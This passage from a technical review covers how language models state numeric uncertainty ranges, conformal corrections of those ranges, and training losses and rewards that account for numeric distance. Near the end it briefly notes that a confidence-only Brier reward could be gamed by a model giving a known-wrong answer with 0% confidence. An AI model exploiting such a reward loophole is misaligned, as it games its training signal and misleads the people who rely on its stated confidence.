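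The researchers also built ranges from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. They read the probability of each whole-number exponent, selected exponents from the most likely down until their combined probability passed the confidence level, and used the lowest and highest selected as the bounds. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, respectively. The interval score improved to 52.7 at the 95% level and 191.0 at 99%, but worsened to 33.3 at 90%. The conformal correction scored better at every level.

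### A possible reason for the narrow ranges

*LLMs are Overconfident* suggests that a model has a reasonable belief about the answer but uses only a random slice of it each time it replies. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range covers 90% of the slice, which is 59% of the full belief. A 99% range covers 64% of the full belief. These figures roughly fit GPT-4o mini's coverage.

But a model that ignored the requested level and always gave the same range would fit about as well. Repeating a question gives a more distinctive test of the hypothesis. If the slices are random and an evaluator asks for a 90% range many times, the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds should converge on the ends of the model's full 90% range. The paper proves this under its assumptions but doesn't report testing it on a model. A model that gave nearly the same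 bounds every time and still missed often would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### Population statistics

Hobor and colleagues found even lower coverage with larger models. They drew 400 questions equally from a personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, a collection of national health statistics, and Glassdoor job data. One question was what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers computed most of the answers from raw data, so models were unlikely to have seen the exact figures.

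The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the answers are survey estimates with sampling error, which may explain a few misses but not rates this far below 95%.

More reasoning didn't consistently help. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 80% to 89% to 82%. Across all the reasoning models, neither errors nor coverage changed significantly with effort, although the ranges became wider. Comparisons between effort levels are unreliable for models that skipped hard questions at low effort, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

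On NHANES questions about percentages, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues conclude that models guess low when they are unsure about health statistics. They also found that models beat a constant guess of 50% on 97.5% of items with true values below 20%, but on only 57.8% of items with true values above 50%. This is much weaker evidence that models guess low, because the constant guess is easier to beat when the true value is far from 50%. If the true value is 10%, any answer below 50% beats it, but if the true value is 60%, only answers between 50% and 70% do.

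In a small experiment with four models, web search made answers worse overall. Answers with search were closer to the truth than answers without it in only 39.8% of comparisons. Search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median absolute error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but with only 32 questions, that drop could be chance. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search interferes with a model's existing knowledge. Search may also have returned published figures for a slightly different group or year, since the exact statistics weren't available.

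### Scaling the correction to each range

Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the model's range, because adding the same amount to every range makes little sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. They found the multiplier that would have made the ranges cover the correct answers to enough of the calibration questions, and made each new range extend that many times the original width on either side of the estimate. If the multiplier is 3, an estimate of 20% with a range of 17% to 23% becomes 2% to 38%.

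The correction brought coverage close to 95% in most groups. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. Because the paper's formula applies the multiplier on both sides, the ranges became four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as the paper says. The coverage before correction supports the larger figure. If errors followed a bell curve, ranges four to ten times too narrow would have contained the truth 16% to 38% of the time, close to the 9% to 44% observed. Ranges two to five times too narrow would have contained it 31% to 67% of the time.

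Each correction used at most 30 calibration questions, because the researchers calibrated every combination of model, effort level and dataset separately. With 19 to 38 questions, the rule for 95% ranges always selects the largest scaled error, so a single odd question determines the width of every range. The researchers recommend at least 15 calibration questions per group, but a 95% guarantee requires at least 19. DeepSeek-Reasoner at low effort answered so few questions that it had about three per dataset.

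### A wider range can still have the wrong center

Suppose a model estimates how common health conditions are, and its estimates are 20 percentage points too low on average, with a spread of 5 points around that average. An evaluator could widen the model's 95% ranges equally on both sides, or first add 20 points to every estimate.

| Correction | Width of 95% range | Coverage | Expected interval score |
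|---|---|---|---|
| Widen around the original estimate | 56 points | 95% | 61 |
| Add 20 points, then set the width | 20 points | 95% | 23 |

Coverage is the same, but the widened ranges are almost three times as wide and the estimates at their centers are still 20 points too low. Most of each widened range lies below the likely true values. The correction doesn't help anyone who uses the model's estimate or the middle of its range.

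An evaluator can partly fix this by correcting each bound separately. If the true values are nearly always far above the lower bounds, the correction will raise the lower bounds as well as the upper ones. Correcting the bounds separately takes at least 39 calibration questions for 95% ranges, because each side is allowed only a 2.5% chance of missing. The point estimates need their own correction, based on the average signed error. An adjustment learned from health questions could make the model's answers about salaries worse.

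### Training losses that respect distance

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not account for how far a wrong digit is from the correct one. If the correct digit is 3, it treats 4 and 7 as equally wrong, as Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*.

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, added a penalty called Number Token Loss, which multiplies each digit's probability by its distance from the correct digit and adds up the results. If the correct digit is 5 and the model gives 60% to 5, 30% to 6 and 10% to 9, the penalty is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7. Models with up to 3 billion parameters improved, and on one task the method matched a network component built specifically to output numbers. DIST²Loss, from *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), instead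 trains the model to give some probability to nearby digits. This worked much better than spreading the same probability evenly over the wrong answers.

*DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own method, Digit Entropy Loss, which sharpens the model's digit probabilities without using distance. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the average log error on school math problems in the last column.

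| Training loss | Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.8% | 0.72 |
| Number Token Loss | 53.8% | 0.78 |
| DIST²Loss | 53.1% | 0.77 |
| Digit Entropy Loss | 55.4% | 0.63 |

Both distance-based losses raised accuracy but also increased the average error. One likely reason is that they measure distance digit by digit. If the correct answer is 200, 199 is off by a total of 19 across its three digits, while 300 is off by 1 in a single digit.

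Zheng and colleagues found that these losses also changed how certain the models were. Number Token Loss made digit probabilities much more concentrated, and DIST²Loss made them much more spread out. Scoring theory predicts the first effect. The Number Token Loss penalty is an average distance, like the first part of CRPS, but it lacks the second part, which gives credit for spread. Used alone, the penalty isn't proper, because the model does best by putting all its probability on the median digit.

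The loss that Zuo and colleagues propose avoids this problem. It compares the model's digit probabilities with the correct digit while treating nearby digits as similar, and its expected value is lowest when the model outputs its real probabilities. It raised exact-match accuracy on math, clock-reading and chart questions for models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters, but that measure doesn't show whether the wrong answers got closer to the correct ones.

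### Rewarding the whole number

Reinforcement learning can score the finished number instead of its digits. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, rewarded models for a small squared error, so that when the truth is 100, an answer of 101 gets a higher reward than an answer of 200. Their method beat the digit-level losses on a benchmark of about 100 prediction tasks, but they warn that it may make the answers less varied. Squared error is lowest when every answer equals the mean, so this training doesn't reward a model for showing its uncertainty.

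Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, used CRPS instead. The model gives 12 answers to each question, and each answer is rewarded by how much it improves the CRPS of the set. Suppose the truth is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. Under squared error, 8 is the worst answer. Under the CRPS reward, 8 and 4 each earn 0.36, while 3 earns only 0.11. The 8 helps because it is the only answer above the truth, and the 3 adds little because 4 is also below the truth and closer to it.

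They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five datasets about computer code and molecules. The CRPS reward gave the most accurate predictions on all five. After a standard rescaling of the spread, the coverage of its 90% ranges was off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for ordinary fine-tuning and 42 for the squared-error reward.

Without the rescaling, the CRPS-trained model could still be very overconfident. The table compares the spread of its answers with its typical error, measured as mean absolute error in the first two rows and root mean squared error in the third.

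| Quantity | Spread, fine-tuning | Spread, squared error | Spread, CRPS | Typical error, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program running time, milliseconds | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Program memory use, bytes | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 | 29,100 |
| Lipophilicity of molecules | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The squared-error reward almost eliminated the spread in memory estimates. The CRPS reward preserved more, but still less than fine-tuning did in all three rows. On running times, training with the CRPS reward gave a worse CRPS on test questions than fine-tuning did (0.339 against 0.307). Park and colleagues attribute this to a few hard cases. Each training question has one correct answer, so a model gets the best possible CRPS on the training data by giving that answer every time. A model that learns its training questions well can therefore become too confident about new ones.

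The training algorithm may contribute too. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO, a common algorithm that Park and colleagues used, makes models overconfident about outcomes that depend on chance. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each question, which biases the training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a forecasting model on a single outcome can teach it to rationalize what happened.

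### When a proper reward increases the error

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to predict how much faster a rewritten program would run on a graphics chip. The model assigned a probability to each of eight ranges of speedup. One version got a reward only when the range it rated most likely was correct, and two others also got a reward based on CRPS or the Brier score.

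| Reward | Change in calibration error (0.441 before) | Change in forecast error (0.643 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct range only | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct range and CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct range and Brier score | −0.106 | +0.130 |

All three rewards improved calibration but made the predicted speeds less accurate. Rewarding only correct ranges also weakened the link between confidence and error, so the model was sometimes confident in predictions that were far off. Adding the Brier score strengthened that link.

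CRPS takes distance into account but helped calibration less than the Brier score, possibly because of its scaling. A model that puts all its probability one range away from the truth loses 1 point under the Brier score but only 0.14 under this version of CRPS. Another possible reason is that the calibration measure, like the Brier score, counted only exact matches. Training with the Brier score improved the model's ability to pick out the fastest programs by 2 percentage points, but the untrained model's results varied by almost 4 points between runs.

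*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the Brier score to grade a model's confidence in its own answer, and adds a reward for correct answers. Without that reward, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. CRPS doesn't have this loophole for numbers, because a model can only score well by putting probability close to the true value.

### Scoring raw or corrected ranges

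Raw ranges are the right ranges to score if users will see the model's replies as written. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal prediction wraps an existing predictor instead of testing whether the model can state good ranges itself.

The evaluator should score the corrected ranges if a product will apply the correction before anyone sees them. Corrected ranges also show whether a model widens its ranges on questions that are hard for it, even if all its original ranges were too narrow. After the correction, the evaluator should compare models by interval score rather than coverage, because the method is designed to bring every model to the same coverage.

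A general benchmark should report both raw and corrected scores. If one model has a worse raw score than another but a better corrected one, its ranges mostly need rescaling. If its score is still poor after correction, the likely causes are inaccurate estimates or ranges whose widths don't match the size of the errors. Every model should get the same calibration questions. Questions from one document should all go into either the calibration set or the test set, because otherwise the test questions will resemble the calibration questions more closely than a user's questions would.

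The evaluator can also build ranges from point answers alone by finding the log error that 90% of the calibration answers stay within and putting that margin around every new answer. If a model's corrected ranges don't score better than these, its stated widths add nothing useful to its point answers.
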